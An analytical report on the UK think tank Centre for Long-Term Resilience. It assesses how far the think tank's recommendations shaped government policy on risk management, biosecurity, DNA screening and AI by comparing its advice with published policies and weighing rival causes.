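# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience: its annual reports and its claims of policy influence

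## What does CLTR say it has achieved, and how does it measure its influence?

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a non-profit think tank in London that advises the UK government on extreme risks from artificial intelligence (AI) and biology, and on how government manages risk in general. CLTR defines extreme risks on its *About* page as "high impact threats with global reach", and its examples include engineered pandemics and the gradual handover of important decisions to AI. Nuclear war and extreme climate change also meet the definition, but CLTR does not currently work on them.

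CLTR's annual reports list government policies that it says it helped to shape. These include changes to the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the government's classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country; the 2023 Biological Security Strategy; and parts of the government's work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Claims like these tend to combine three questions: whether CLTR took part in making the policy, whether the policy matched its advice, and whether the policy would have been different without it. A yes to one does not settle the others, and the last is by far the hardest to answer.

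CLTR began work around 2019. It was first called Alpenglow, according to the *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, and its registered company name has been Alpenglow Group Limited. In 2021 its chief executive was Angus Mercer, a former policy adviser in the development secretary's office, and its director was Sophie Dannreuther, a former strategy consultant in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. The founding team seems to have been two people. In a job advert that summer, *We are hiring for a Head of Risk Management Policy* (2021), CLTR planned four hires that would bring it to six. By 2023 it had nine staff and hoped for fifteen by 2025, according to *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, a profile by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors.

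For most of its life, CLTR has had three policy areas: AI, biosecurity and government risk management. CLTR's *Operations Associate* advert, which was in circulation in June 2026, describes the mission more narrowly as covering "extreme AI and biological risks", and its two posts are in an AI unit and a biosecurity unit. This does not show that CLTR has stopped working on risk management, but the change is relevant because several of its early claims concern that area.

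Much of CLTR's work is private. *Our Work*, a list of its activities from March to May 2024, describes much of what CLTR does as workshops, briefings and reports for the UK government. The 2021 advert for the risk management post allotted about 55% of the role to advocacy, through advice notes, meetings, workshops and crisis simulations, with public campaigns only "as needed". CLTR works this way because its founders thought that urgent political business crowds out long-term problems, and they offered officials "extra hands" for work they had no time to do. A busy official can presumably make more use of a comment on a draft than of a published critique of the final text. But outsiders rarely see the advice, so they cannot easily compare it with what the government then did.

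### *Future Proof*, the baseline for later claims

That comparison is possible for CLTR's first report, *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021). *Future Proof* argued that Covid-19 had opened a short period in which government might accept large changes, and proposed nineteen actions for the next twelve months. Toby Ord, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had written *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. Ten of the nineteen recommendations have cost estimates, which total £53.4 million a year plus a one-off £3 million. About two thirds of the yearly sum would go on computing power. The report also rates how much attention government was already giving each area, from green (extensive) through amber to red (almost none).

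| Area and rating | Recommendations with a cost | Recommendations without one |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (amber) | Update the NSRA, apply the "three lines of defence" and install a Chief Risk Officer (£8.3m a year); create a red team and run frequent scenario exercises (£800,000 a year); set up a Defence Software Safety Authority (£5m a year) | Lead on global resilience to all extreme risks; revise the Treasury's discount rate; study how to make the electrical grid more resilient |
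| Biosecurity (amber/red) | Make one body responsible for preparedness against all biological threats (£1m a year); offer a prize for clinical metagenomics (£3m once); establish a Biosecurity Leadership Council and a liaison officer (£1m a year) | Screen all DNA synthesis for dangerous pathogens and regulate synthesis machines |
| AI (amber) | Track progress in AI research (£600,000 a year); bring technical experts into government (£1.5m a year); stress-test the security of computer and AI systems throughout their lifetime (£200,000 a year) | Keep AI out of nuclear command and control; update the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons |
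| Research (green/amber) | Provide free computing for AI safety research and socially beneficial uses (£35m a year) | Spend more on AI safety, applied biosecurity and long-term forecasting |

A red team attacks its own side's plans to find weak points. Clinical metagenomics reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for. The Treasury's discount rate determines how much a benefit decades away is worth today, and a high rate makes preparation for rare disasters look like poor value.

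The recommendations vary a good deal in how much a later match with government policy would prove. It is easy to check whether a government has appointed a Chief Risk Officer. But "Invest further in AI safety R&D" is so loose that almost any new budget line would satisfy it. Many governments were also spending more on AI at the time, so a match would have been likely anyway. The specific proposals are much better evidence, whether or not they were adopted.

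One of the most specific is the redesign of risk management. The three lines model, which *Future Proof* calls by its older name, three lines of defence, comes from the corporate world. In a bank, the traders own the risks they take. A risk department, usually under a chief risk officer, sets limits and challenges the traders. Internal auditors, who belong to neither group, check that both are doing their jobs. The aim is that nobody assesses their own work and that every risk has an owner whom someone else can hold to account.

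In government, departments would own the risks. *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, which Ord and colleagues submitted to Parliament, proposed eight Risk Ownership Units, each with two to six civil servants managing the relevant extreme risks day to day. One would cover AI in the business department, another biological security in the health department or the new health protection institute, and another extreme climate change. A Chief Risk Officer, in the overseeing line, would check that each risk had an owner and an adequate plan, but would not manage any single risk. An independent body would then check both the owners and the overseers. Ord and colleagues thought the existing system was weaker at accountability than at spotting risks, which they thought the UK did reasonably well by international standards.

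*Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a submission from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, includes the proposal and recommends that the UK urge other countries to adopt the three lines and encourage their Chief Risk Officers to meet every year. CLTR was still briefing Labour, then in opposition, on a similar structure in spring 2024. This suggests ministers had not fully adopted it by then, nearly two years after the twelve months in *Future Proof* had run out.

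### The annual reports and their wording

CLTR published its annual report for 2021 in August 2022, for 2022 in February 2023, for 2023 in November 2024 and for 2024 in September 2025. The launch pages for *Annual Report 2021* and *Annual Report 2022* carry the same short description of CLTR's mission and methods, with no policy, figure or setback. The EA Forum entry's only details from the 2022 report are about funding, including more than £1 million from a private foundation.

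Longterm Wiki's *2023 Annual Report* entry preserves the launch text for CLTR's 2023 report. In it, CLTR promises an account of its "achievements and high-impact activity" and calls 2023 a "pivotal year". It highlights that the UK had become a world leader in AI safety and had announced an ambitious biosecurity strategy, but does not describe its own role in either development. The wiki's editors refer in their summary to CLTR's contributions to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The launch text does not mention the summit, so the summary is weak evidence of those contributions.

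CLTR and its supporters used more exact wording in what they wrote around the same dates, though their verbs varied with the audience. In the 2021 job advert, CLTR said that it had "helped bring these challenges to the attention of senior policymakers". Immediately after this, it mentioned the Integrated Review, the government's statement of security and foreign policy from earlier that year, which stressed resilience to catastrophic events. A reader will probably infer a connection, although CLTR does not assert one. *Future Proof* cannot have caused the Review's emphasis on resilience, because it quotes the Review and welcomes its promise of a national resilience strategy. CLTR's private advice before the Review might have played some part.

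Founders Pledge's 2023 profile of CLTR makes the boldest claims of these texts. Founders Pledge says that CLTR gave input on the Ministry of Defence's AI strategy and that the ministry adopted many of its recommendations. It also says that CLTR helped the Cabinet Office refresh the Biological Security Strategy, that this led to the inclusion of CLTR's recommendations, and that the strategy "relied on" CLTR's expertise and network. On risk management, it says CLTR "contributed" to the NSRA looking five years ahead instead of two, and to the government starting a separate exercise on chronic risks, which build up over years, unlike acute risks, which arrive as emergencies. "Contributed" leaves room for other causes, while "relied on" comes close to claiming that the strategy would have been worse or different without CLTR. Founders Pledge was recommending CLTR to donors, and its profile does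 not show how these claims were established.

CLTR's lists of its own work are much more modest. For spring 2024 it wrote that it had "provided comments", "submitted" commentaries and was "continuing to advise" the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that took charge of AI policy in 2023. *AI Policy Manager / Senior AI Policy Manager*, a later CLTR job advert, similarly says that CLTR had convened workshops with DSIT, given proposals on advanced AI to the government's AI Security Institute and argued for frontier AI regulation at a roundtable with the secretary of state. In both cases CLTR describes actions that outsiders could in principle confirm, and makes no claim about their results.

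CLTR hardly mentions setbacks in any of this. It comes closest in the 2021 advert, which warns applicants that the feedback loops between advocacy and impact "are often slow". In the 2023 launch text it adds that a huge amount of work remains, but every organisation with a mission could say the same, and the statement also gives readers a reason to donate. A list of the recommendations that ministers considered and rejected would be more useful, because nobody can work out a success rate without one.

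### What CLTR counts

A theory of change is an organisation's account of the steps by which its work should lead to the result it wants. In the standard form, described in CREST's *Why evaluation is vital*, inputs allow activities, activities produce outputs, outputs have short- or medium-term effects called outcomes, and outcomes lead to a long-term impact. CLTR's account fits this form fairly well. Its inputs are its staff and a network of academic and technical experts. Its activities, according to the EA Forum entry, include explaining extreme risks, advising on decisions and red-teaming them, holding workshops, proposing policies and helping to place experts inside government. The outputs are briefs, commentaries and evidence to Parliament. The outcome would be a change in policy, and the impact would be fewer or less damaging disasters. CLTR also hopes other countries will copy the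 UK, which it calls a policy "test-bed and trendsetter".

Most of what CLTR reports publicly is near the start of that chain. In the three months from March 2024, it published papers on AI-driven disinformation and on AI tools for biology, and completed a brief for DSIT on risk governance at AI companies. It sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of chronic risks. It also gave written evidence to one parliamentary committee and oral evidence to another, commented on the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety, and joined a roundtable with the secretary of state. This is a busy quarter for a small team, and it shows real access to policymakers, but it doesn't show what they did with the work, such as whether the six commentaries changed any of the assessments.

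Testimonials are another kind of evidence. Seven public figures endorsed *Future Proof* at its launch, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, the former cabinet minister Oliver Letwin and Pauline Neville-Jones, a member of Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. Their support probably helped CLTR get a hearing. But they were recommending that government act on the report, and could not yet know whether it would. A statement from the official who drafted a later strategy would be stronger evidence of influence than all seven endorsements. Two of the seven, Browne and the astronomer Martin Rees, had ties to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose staff helped write the report.

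The measure closest to an outcome is a comparison of CLTR's advice with published policy. The Founders Pledge claim about the defence AI strategy is essentially such a comparison. The method is reasonable, and readers can check the result if the advice is public and dated. It can show whether the policy matches the advice, but not how many of the matching points the ministry had already decided to include or had heard from someone else.

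None of CLTR's launch texts, activity lists or adverts estimates what would have happened to a policy had CLTR not acted, or names an outside evaluator. Taylor (2022), in *Evaluating Capacity-Strengthening Impact*, describes how one large study, the evaluation of the Think Tank Initiative, developed. In that ten-year programme, several donors supported more than 40 think tanks in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It would be unfair to expect a study that large from an organisation of nine people, but CLTR's larger funders could pay for a much smaller one.

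### Why influence is hard to measure, and what can be done

No experiment can measure CLTR's influence on a policy such as the UK's Biological Security Strategy, because there is no second UK government, without CLTR's advice, to compare with the first. Policy also tends to come out of long processes with many participants. A review on Capacity4dev, the European Commission's site for development practitioners, found that successful influence emerged from long-running interactions between diverse people, knowledge and institutions, which individual projects supported. If that is right, it makes little sense to credit CLTR with a specific share of a policy.

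Credit is even harder to divide because people around CLTR also had roles elsewhere. *Future Proof* had eleven authors, who came from CLTR, the Cambridge centre and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Cassidy Nelson was helping to lead biosecurity research at the Oxford institute while sitting on CLTR's board. Jess Whittlestone, another of the eleven, was CLTR's head of AI policy by November 2022, according to its news list. Ord had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. An idea from *Future Proof* that appears in a government document may have come through any of these people or organisations, or may have started elsewhere. For example, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk credits the proposal for a national biosecurity centre to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy.

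CLTR's influence is also hard to measure when officials already agree with it. A civil servant who wants a longer time horizon in the NSRA has good reason to invite comments from a think tank that wants the same. The think tank then sees its advice accepted, although the decision was largely made before it gave any. Its support might still have mattered, by giving the official an outside expert to cite against sceptical colleagues, but that is a smaller effect than changing someone's mind. Covid-19 also affected the whole period, and would have pushed any government to look again at pandemics and risk assessment, with or without CLTR.

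Evaluators have two main methods for cases like this. One is process tracing, in which they list the competing explanations for a decision and ask what evidence they would expect to find if each were true. For example, if CLTR caused the change in the NSRA's horizon from two years to five, its advice must have come before the decision. Showing that it did would prove little, because plenty of other advice also came before the decision. An internal email in which an official proposes five years and cites CLTR's note would be far stronger evidence, because it would be hard to explain any other way. The absence of such an email would not count for much against CLTR, because so little of this correspondence becomes public.

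Contribution analysis starts from the theory of change. The evaluator sets out each step between the advice and the policy, gathers evidence for each, looks for other influences that could explain the result, and revises the account where it is weak. The evaluator usually concludes that an organisation was or was not a plausible part of the cause, without giving a numerical estimate. Jensen (2025) and co-authors took a related approach to ten years of research influence on policy, using surveys, interviews and workshops to combine the views of insiders and outsiders into one theory of change. Outside views matter because an organisation's staff know much more about their own efforts than about everyone else's.

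Neither method works fully without access to officials and files, but public documents can still support five simpler tests. To test participation, a reader can check whether somebody other than CLTR recorded its involvement, for instance in a committee transcript or a list of consultees. To test for a match, a reader can check whether the policy contains something specific that CLTR had already recommended in similar words. Official acknowledgement is stronger when a government text credits CLTR with a particular idea than when it only names CLTR. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) offers the weaker kind, thanking CLTR as one of more than twenty civil society reviewers.

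Rival causes can be tested by checking whether another body made the same recommendation earlier or had more power over the result, and whether events would have forced the change anyway. Public evidence rarely gets closer than this to showing what would have happened without CLTR's work. Implementation needs separate evidence, such as a budget, a filled post or an enforced rule, because a department can adopt a recommended sentence without acting on it.

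## Did CLTR change UK risk management and the Biological Security Strategy?

The UK government published its Resilience Framework, a plan for how the country prepares for emergencies up to 2030, on 19 December 2022. It created a Head of Resilience, a resilience sub-committee of the National Security Council and an annual statement to Parliament. Earlier that year, officials had revised the NSRA's method to look five years ahead instead of two for some risks. Founders Pledge later wrote that CLTR had contributed to the longer horizon.

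CLTR claimed no credit at the time. Its *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework*, published the same week, welcomed both changes and listed six areas that needed more work. The first was risk governance, because the Framework had neither the three lines model nor a Chief Risk Officer. CLTR thought the Head of Resilience might do a similar job, but only with real power to oversee departments and while reporting to both the chair of the new sub-committee, ideally the Prime Minister, and the chair of an independent resilience institute. Its model for the institute was the Climate Change Committee, a statutory body outside government that reports to Parliament.

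The post that ministers created was much weaker than the one CLTR wanted. According to the UK Government's *Government to strengthen national resilience* (2022), the Head of Resilience would guide best practice, set guidance and encourage departments to follow standards. None of these duties lets the post-holder hold a department to account. The government did promise to clarify who was responsible for each risk in the NSRA, which is closer to what CLTR wanted.

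The government lengthened its time horizon for assessing risks, but by much less than CLTR wanted. CLTR asked for a horizon of 15 to 25 years for chronic catastrophic and existential risks because it thought five years would miss some of them.

### Who else wanted these reforms?

The government traced the Framework to the Integrated Review of March 2021. The Cabinet Office also had the Royal Academy of Engineering review the NSRA's method in 2021, which gave the Academy a more direct way to influence the time horizon than a think tank would normally have. In December 2021 the House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning called for a Government Chief Risk Officer. Covid-19 had also just shown the harm that poor preparation can do. The government's release mentions "external challenges" to the NSRA but does not identify who made them, so it doesn't show how to divide the credit.

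The Lords committee's influence is hard to separate from CLTR's, because CLTR had sent the committee evidence. If the peers took the idea of a Chief Risk Officer from that evidence, their report reflected CLTR's influence. This makes little difference here, because the Framework did not include the post.

The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report came out in July 2024, too late to have prompted the Framework or the new horizon. It recommended an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness, similar to the institute CLTR had proposed in 2022. The similarity shows agreement between two outside bodies rather than influence on government.

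CLTR may have had more effect on ministers' early language. In July 2021 Penny Mordaunt, then a Cabinet Office minister, promised a "fundamental step change" in resilience and spoke of "the prospects of humanity against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters". Her wording closely resembles that of *Future Proof*, which appeared at around the same time. But in December 2022 CLTR complained that AI, climate and biological risks needed more prominence, "as originally called for by the Cabinet Office". If CLTR did shape the early language, much of that effect had gone by the time the Framework appeared.

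### Chronic risks

CLTR's response to the Framework also suggested that chronic catastrophic risks "may also need a separate register". In July 2025, the same month as its Resilience Action Plan, the UK government published something similar, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It assesses 26 long-term risks and sits alongside the National Risk Register, which covers acute ones. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science devised a new method for it because they thought estimates of probability and impact were less suited to slow, systemic problems. They reviewed the literature, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect one another.

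The analysis resembles CLTR's suggestion more in form than in content. CLTR had catastrophic and existential risks in mind, whereas the 26 risks include fraud, plant pests and skills shortages as well as the effects of AI and of engineering biology (the design of new biological parts and organisms). The analysis has no single time horizon, although it advises organisations to work through scenarios from one year ahead to twenty years and beyond. Its mitigations are examples, and some may not be government policy.

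CLTR took part in the later stages of the analysis, sending six commentaries on the drafts in spring 2024 that drew on its AI and biosecurity units. If each commentary dealt with one risk, CLTR commented on fewer than a quarter of the risks. The government's chief scientific adviser thanks outside contributors only as a group in her foreword. CLTR's comments on the drafts are not evidence that it prompted the analysis, which was already under way. For that, CLTR would need to show that its earlier advice reached the officials who decided to treat chronic risks separately. Ministers plan to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, and comparing the two might show whether the focus is shifting towards the extreme risks CLTR cares about.

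### The Biological Security Strategy

CLTR's claim about the Biological Security Strategy, which the government published on 12 June 2023, is more direct. In *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)*, Rose, Nelson and colleagues (2023) wrote that several commitments "reflect our organisations' respective recommendations", referring to CLTR, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science. "Reflect" means that the commitments match the recommendations, but leaves open whether the recommendations caused them. Because the sentence covers three organisations, some of the commitments may match recommendations made by the other two and not by CLTR.

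The evidence that CLTR took part in consultations on the strategy seems solid. Rose and colleagues report that they answered the Cabinet Office's open call for evidence and then joined a series of roundtables with its Biological Security team. The UK Government's *Biological Security Strategy* (2022), a summary of the public response, reports that the Cabinet Office received 61 submissions representing 118 individuals and organisations, nearly half of them from academia or research, and treated them as one of several sources. The summary does not name the respondents. But the UK Government's *Dowden*, the press release for the strategy's launch, quotes both Cassidy Nelson, CLTR's head of biosecurity policy, and the government's chief scientific adviser. The quotation shows that officials knew CLTR and expected it to be supportive, but it is not evidence that CLTR changed the strategy's text.

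In the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023), the government made the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, responsible for the whole strategy and promised that a senior official would oversee delivery until 2030. This is close to the recommendation in *Future Proof* that one body be accountable for all biological threats. However, the call for evidence had asked whether there should be a single accountable role or body, so officials were already considering one. Of the respondents, 31% supported the idea and 54% skipped the question, so about two thirds of those who answered were in favour. CLTR was one of a fairly large group of supporters, though *Future Proof* could have helped to get the question into the call for evidence.

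Rose and colleagues overstate the match on outside audit. They were "especially delighted" to see an external audit function, in line with the three lines model. The government promised an external advisory board of experts, innovators and investors, convened by a group of departmental chief scientific advisers, to offer "authoritative independent challenge and advice". Even if its advice is independent, a board that officials convene to advise them is not an auditor. The strategy does assign each outcome to a lead department and put a senior official above them, so the first two lines are more or less there, but the third, audit, is largely missing.

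The government's plans for biosurveillance (monitoring disease in people, animals, plants and the environment) closely match CLTR's proposals, though this is weak evidence of its influence. The government planned a National Biosurveillance Network that would begin with existing systems and later add metagenomics, which CLTR had long favoured. But three public agencies were already scoping the network for health, food and farming, and scientists had built a national sequencing network during the pandemic. Many respondents to the call for evidence also wanted better surveillance.

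The promise of regular exercises is similarly weak evidence of CLTR's influence. *Future Proof* had recommended frequent exercises, but the Resilience Framework had already committed the government to reviving its national exercise programme. It would also have been strange for a biosecurity strategy to leave exercises out after Covid-19.

### One recommendation from start to finish

The Biosecurity Leadership Council is a better test, because the name is distinctive and the idea has a public history. In August 2019 fifteen academics and biosecurity practitioners met in Oxford to prepare evidence for Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy. They began with 46 ideas, examined eight in detail and agreed on four. *UK Government's approach to emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons* (Nelson, Bonsall and colleagues, 2019) proposed one of the four, a Biosecurity Leadership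 Council, to the committee. The council would have one chair from inside government and one from outside. It would bring outside expertise into policy and explain policy to the people it affected, and it could map biosecurity risks and opportunities across the country.

*Future Proof* repeated the proposal in 2021, and the government adopted it in 2023 under the same name. The 2019 evidence and the strategy both describe a "two-way" exchange with people outside government. But Nelson and colleagues wanted a central meeting point for everyone in UK biosecurity, whereas the government wanted a narrower forum on responsible innovation, mainly with industry and academia.

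Whether this counts as CLTR's influence depends on whether "CLTR" means the organisation or the people involved. None of the 2019 authors gave CLTR as an affiliation. Nelson was then at the Future of Humanity Institute and took up her post at CLTR later, according to CLTR's *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy*. Piers Millett, another of the 2019 authors, also co-wrote the 2023 response. That response calls a 2019 submission "our" proposal, which is a fair description of the people's role but less so of the organisation's. CLTR took up an idea from a wider Oxford group, promoted it and later employed one of its main authors.

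The government does not credit anyone for the idea in the strategy's passages on the council. Nelson and colleagues took the UK Synthetic Biology Leadership Council as their model, and officials could have copied it without their help. Respondents to the call for evidence also wanted more forums for outside expertise, so the government would quite possibly have set up a similar body anyway. It is less likely to have chosen the same name independently, and the roundtables gave CLTR and its co-authors a chance to argue for the idea.

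The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025) records that DSIT established the council in 2023 and that it had met six times by July 2025. By then it was called the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel, and a minister, Lord Vallance, chaired it. This differs considerably from the 2019 design, which had two chairs and a wide remit. Still, experts from industry, universities and think tanks meet officials every quarter, and CLTR is a member. The public record supports the claim that a network including future CLTR staff made a real contribution, but it does not show that the council would not exist without CLTR.

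The 2019 group also recommended a National Centre for Biosecurity and Biosafety to change the culture of industry and academia. The government is now spending more than £1.83 billion on a Network of National Biosecurity Centres, but these are laboratories, so they don't match the recommendation despite the similar name.

### What the government has delivered

When the government announced that it was spending £1.5 billion a year to support the strategy, Rose and colleagues commended this at the top of their response, but wrote further down that it was "not clear whether this is newly allocated funding". The government later reported that it had assessed all biosecurity spending in detail after the launch. This is consistent with the £1.5 billion being largely a total of existing budgets, but does not prove it.

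Delivery has been fairly good by the government's own account, and the strategy survived the change of government in 2024. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the strategy's second implementation report, covers the year to July 2026. Eighteen of a planned thirty NHS sites were setting up metagenomic testing for severe respiratory illness. Diagnosis took seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. The government had also run Exercise Pegasus, its largest ever pandemic exercise, in which thousands of people responded to a fictional enterovirus. An assessment from King's College London also found that delivery had mostly matched the strategy's ambition.

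In June 2023, ministers promised regular exercises and the Biothreats Radar, a tool that gives officials a near real-time view of biological threats. The Covid-19 Inquiry published its first report a year later, so it seems to have influenced how the government kept these promises but not the decision to make them. The designers of Exercise Pegasus used the Inquiry's lessons, and the government credits the report with part of the thinking behind the Radar.

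Neither implementation report mentions the external advisory board that CLTR welcomed, though the chief scientific advisers' group does appear and meets every quarter. The board may still exist, since the government withholds information about some of its biosecurity work for security reasons, but outsiders have no evidence that anyone independent is checking delivery. CLTR had also asked for measurable targets for each of the fifteen outcomes by September 2023. The government has since built a monitoring framework with a range of metrics, but it is for internal use.

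### DNA synthesis screening and microbial forensics

CLTR's best-documented influence on biosecurity may be on the government's commitment to screening synthetic DNA orders, which was quite vague in 2023. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check the sequence and the customer before they fill an order, to stop anyone buying the parts of a dangerous pathogen by post. Nelson and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the UK had no rules or guidance on this, and *Future Proof* called for screening of all DNA synthesis. In the strategy, the government wrote only that measures "could include incentivising" screening. Rose and colleagues then asked for a formal commitment to look at regulation.

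CLTR kept working on synthetic nucleic acid screening. Sophie Rose told a UK parliamentary committee that screening was one of two areas that had taken up most of her work over the previous year. A CLTR report set out four stages for the UK, beginning with guidance on how to screen. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) issued such guidance in October 2024, titled *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*. According to the 2025 implementation report, DSIT did so on the recommendation of the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel.

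Lord Vallance confirmed in a written answer of February 2026, available in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), that DSIT "regularly engages" CLTR, including through its membership of the panel. DSIT had also invited CLTR to present a cost-benefit analysis of screening to officials and panel members that January. This is much better evidence of participation than CLTR's own lists, because it comes from the minister in charge. However, the answer does not show that CLTR was already on the panel when the panel recommended the guidance, and a second group of experts joined between the two implementation reports. Others had also wanted screening for years, including the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with its own screening protocol.

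CLTR has not yet persuaded the government to make screening mandatory. Screening was still voluntary in July 2026, when the government planned to decide within a year whether to give the guidance legal force. If it does, the cost-benefit analysis will be an unusually good test of CLTR's influence, because the advice, its date and its audience were all on record before the decision.

There is much less evidence that CLTR influenced UK work on microbial forensics, which traces a pathogen to its source and looks for signs of engineering. After the strategy, the government launched a consortium of ten laboratories for this work. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory leads it, and already ran a programme to analyse and attribute biological materials. The implementation reports describe the consortium at some length without mentioning CLTR, so any claim by CLTR to have influenced it would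 need separate evidence.

| Recommendation | Government action | Closeness of match | Rival sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Risk Officer and three lines model | Head of Resilience (2022) | Weak | Lords committee, which had CLTR's evidence |
| Horizon of 15 to 25 years for chronic risks | NSRA horizon raised from two to five years for some risks (2022) | Partial | Royal Academy of Engineering review; Covid-19 |
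| Separate register for chronic catastrophic risks | *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) | Close in form, looser in content | Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science |
| One body accountable for biological threats | Lead minister and senior official (2023) | Close | Officials' own consultation question; other respondents |
| Independent audit of biosecurity | Promise of an external advisory board (2023) | Weak | Existing scientific advisory committees |
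| Metagenomic surveillance | National Biosurveillance Network; 18 NHS sites by 2026 | Close | Health, food and farming agencies; pandemic sequencing |
| Biosecurity Leadership Council | Council promised in 2023, now an advisory panel | Same name at first, narrower remit | Nelson and colleagues; Synthetic Biology Leadership Council |
| Frequent exercises | Exercise Pegasus | Close, but the request was general | Resilience Framework; Covid-19 and its Inquiry |
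| Screening of all DNA synthesis | Voluntary guidance (2024) | Partial | Nelson and colleagues; International Gene Synthesis Consortium |

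## Did CLTR shape UK policy and institutions for AI?

The clearest case of CLTR influencing UK policy on AI is probably the Defence AI Strategy, which the Ministry of Defence published on 15 June 2022. In a response the following week, *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues said they had commented on parts of earlier drafts and were working with the ministry on structures and practices to reduce the risks of military AI. They welcomed "many important commitments" that "reflect our recommendations", and listed four. Only one of the seven authors, Jess Whittlestone, worked for CLTR. Five came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and one from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), so "our" refers to three organisations.

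The most distinctive match is on extreme risks. The Ministry of Defence promised in its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) to consider "extreme and even existential risks" as it developed security policy on AI. "Existential risk" is a common term among the researchers around these three organisations but an unusual one for a defence ministry, so somebody from that community probably contributed to it, though not necessarily someone at CLTR. The promise is also modest, since it only commits the ministry to keep such risks in mind.

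The other three commitments are weaker evidence, because almost any defence ministry adopting AI would make them. They were to lead internationally on responsible use, to pioneer new ways of testing AI, and to give the ministry's teams clear frameworks for spotting safety, legal and ethical risks early. The ministry also had plenty of other advice on responsible use. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the companion policy, its ethical principles came out of 18 months of consultation with more than 100 experts. The policy names the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as the ministry's partner in this work and credits an AI Ethics Advisory Panel with a "crucial role". Those credits concern the principles, so they do not weaken the case that CLTR influenced the ministry on existential risks.

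*Future Proof* allows a stricter test of CLTR's influence, because its defence recommendations were public a year before the strategy. It recommended keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The ministry promised human political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which still allows AI in command and control. *Future Proof* also recommended a new Defence Software Safety Authority, but the ministry left the existing Defence Safety Authority to examine how to assure AI. Founders Pledge's claim that the ministry adopted many of CLTR's recommendations may be true of the private comments on drafts, but the ministry adopted neither of these two.

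Whittlestone and colleagues still asked the ministry to explain how it would rethink its safety rules for AI, to recruit specialists in AI safety and ethics, to consider the three lines model, and to set up an advisory panel on extreme risks from military AI, which they offered to support. They also worried that the ministry, which wanted to adopt AI "at pace", would do so faster than it could check that the systems were reliable.

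The ministry has since done more to assign responsibility, though the changes do not point to CLTR's influence. In 2024 it issued JSP 936, its main policy on safe and responsible AI. Each part of the ministry then nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). But the companion policy of June 2022 had already promised an accountable officer for AI ethics in each major part of the organisation, so CLTR's response cannot have prompted the idea. These officers make sure their own organisations have the right processes, which is useful, but they are not the independent third line. The ministry's summary of the 2025 report does not mention a panel on extreme risks.

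### The Bletchley Park summit and the AI Security Institute

CLTR's part in the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is much harder to establish. CLTR claims no specific role in the launch text for its 2023 report, so the best evidence is what it published at the time. It posted an account of its summit-related work at the end of August, a report on AI and biotechnology two weeks before the summit, and reflections on the event afterwards. It also worked on CETaS's *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), an August guide for UK policymakers from a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Ministers had already committed to the summit by the end of August, so this work could have affected the agenda but not the decision to hold it. Private advice from earlier in the year might have had more influence.

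Public credit for the AI Safety Summit goes to others, and no official seems to have publicly singled out CLTR for the idea of the summit or for its agenda. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired it, according to the AI Safety Institute. The law firm Slaughter and May names Matt Clifford as Sunak's representative for the summit. A ministerial statement to UK Parliament mentions demonstrations by the government's Frontier AI Taskforce and a discussion paper on the risks. The UK government also engaged with hundreds of people and organisations beforehand, and the British Academy's *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* describes the Academy as DSIT's partner on one of four official preparatory events. An invitation to attend would be much weaker evidence of influence, showing only that officials valued CLTR's presence.

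The summit's focus suited CLTR. Some critics complained that it concentrated on existential risks at the expense of current ones, and Clifford replied that the models under discussion were due in 2024. But Sunak had little need for a think tank to interest him in the subject. The Institute for Government described him as "in his element" when talking about technology.

The AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, grew out of the government's AI taskforce. A LessWrong post, *Update on the UK AI Taskforce & upcoming AI Safety Summit*, reports that the government committed £100 million to the taskforce in April 2023, put Ian Hogarth in charge, and modelled it on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce. *Future Proof* had proposed something similar but much smaller, with £2.1 million a year to track progress in AI and bring technical experts into government. The institute now does both, and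 has over a hundred technical experts, according to the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026).

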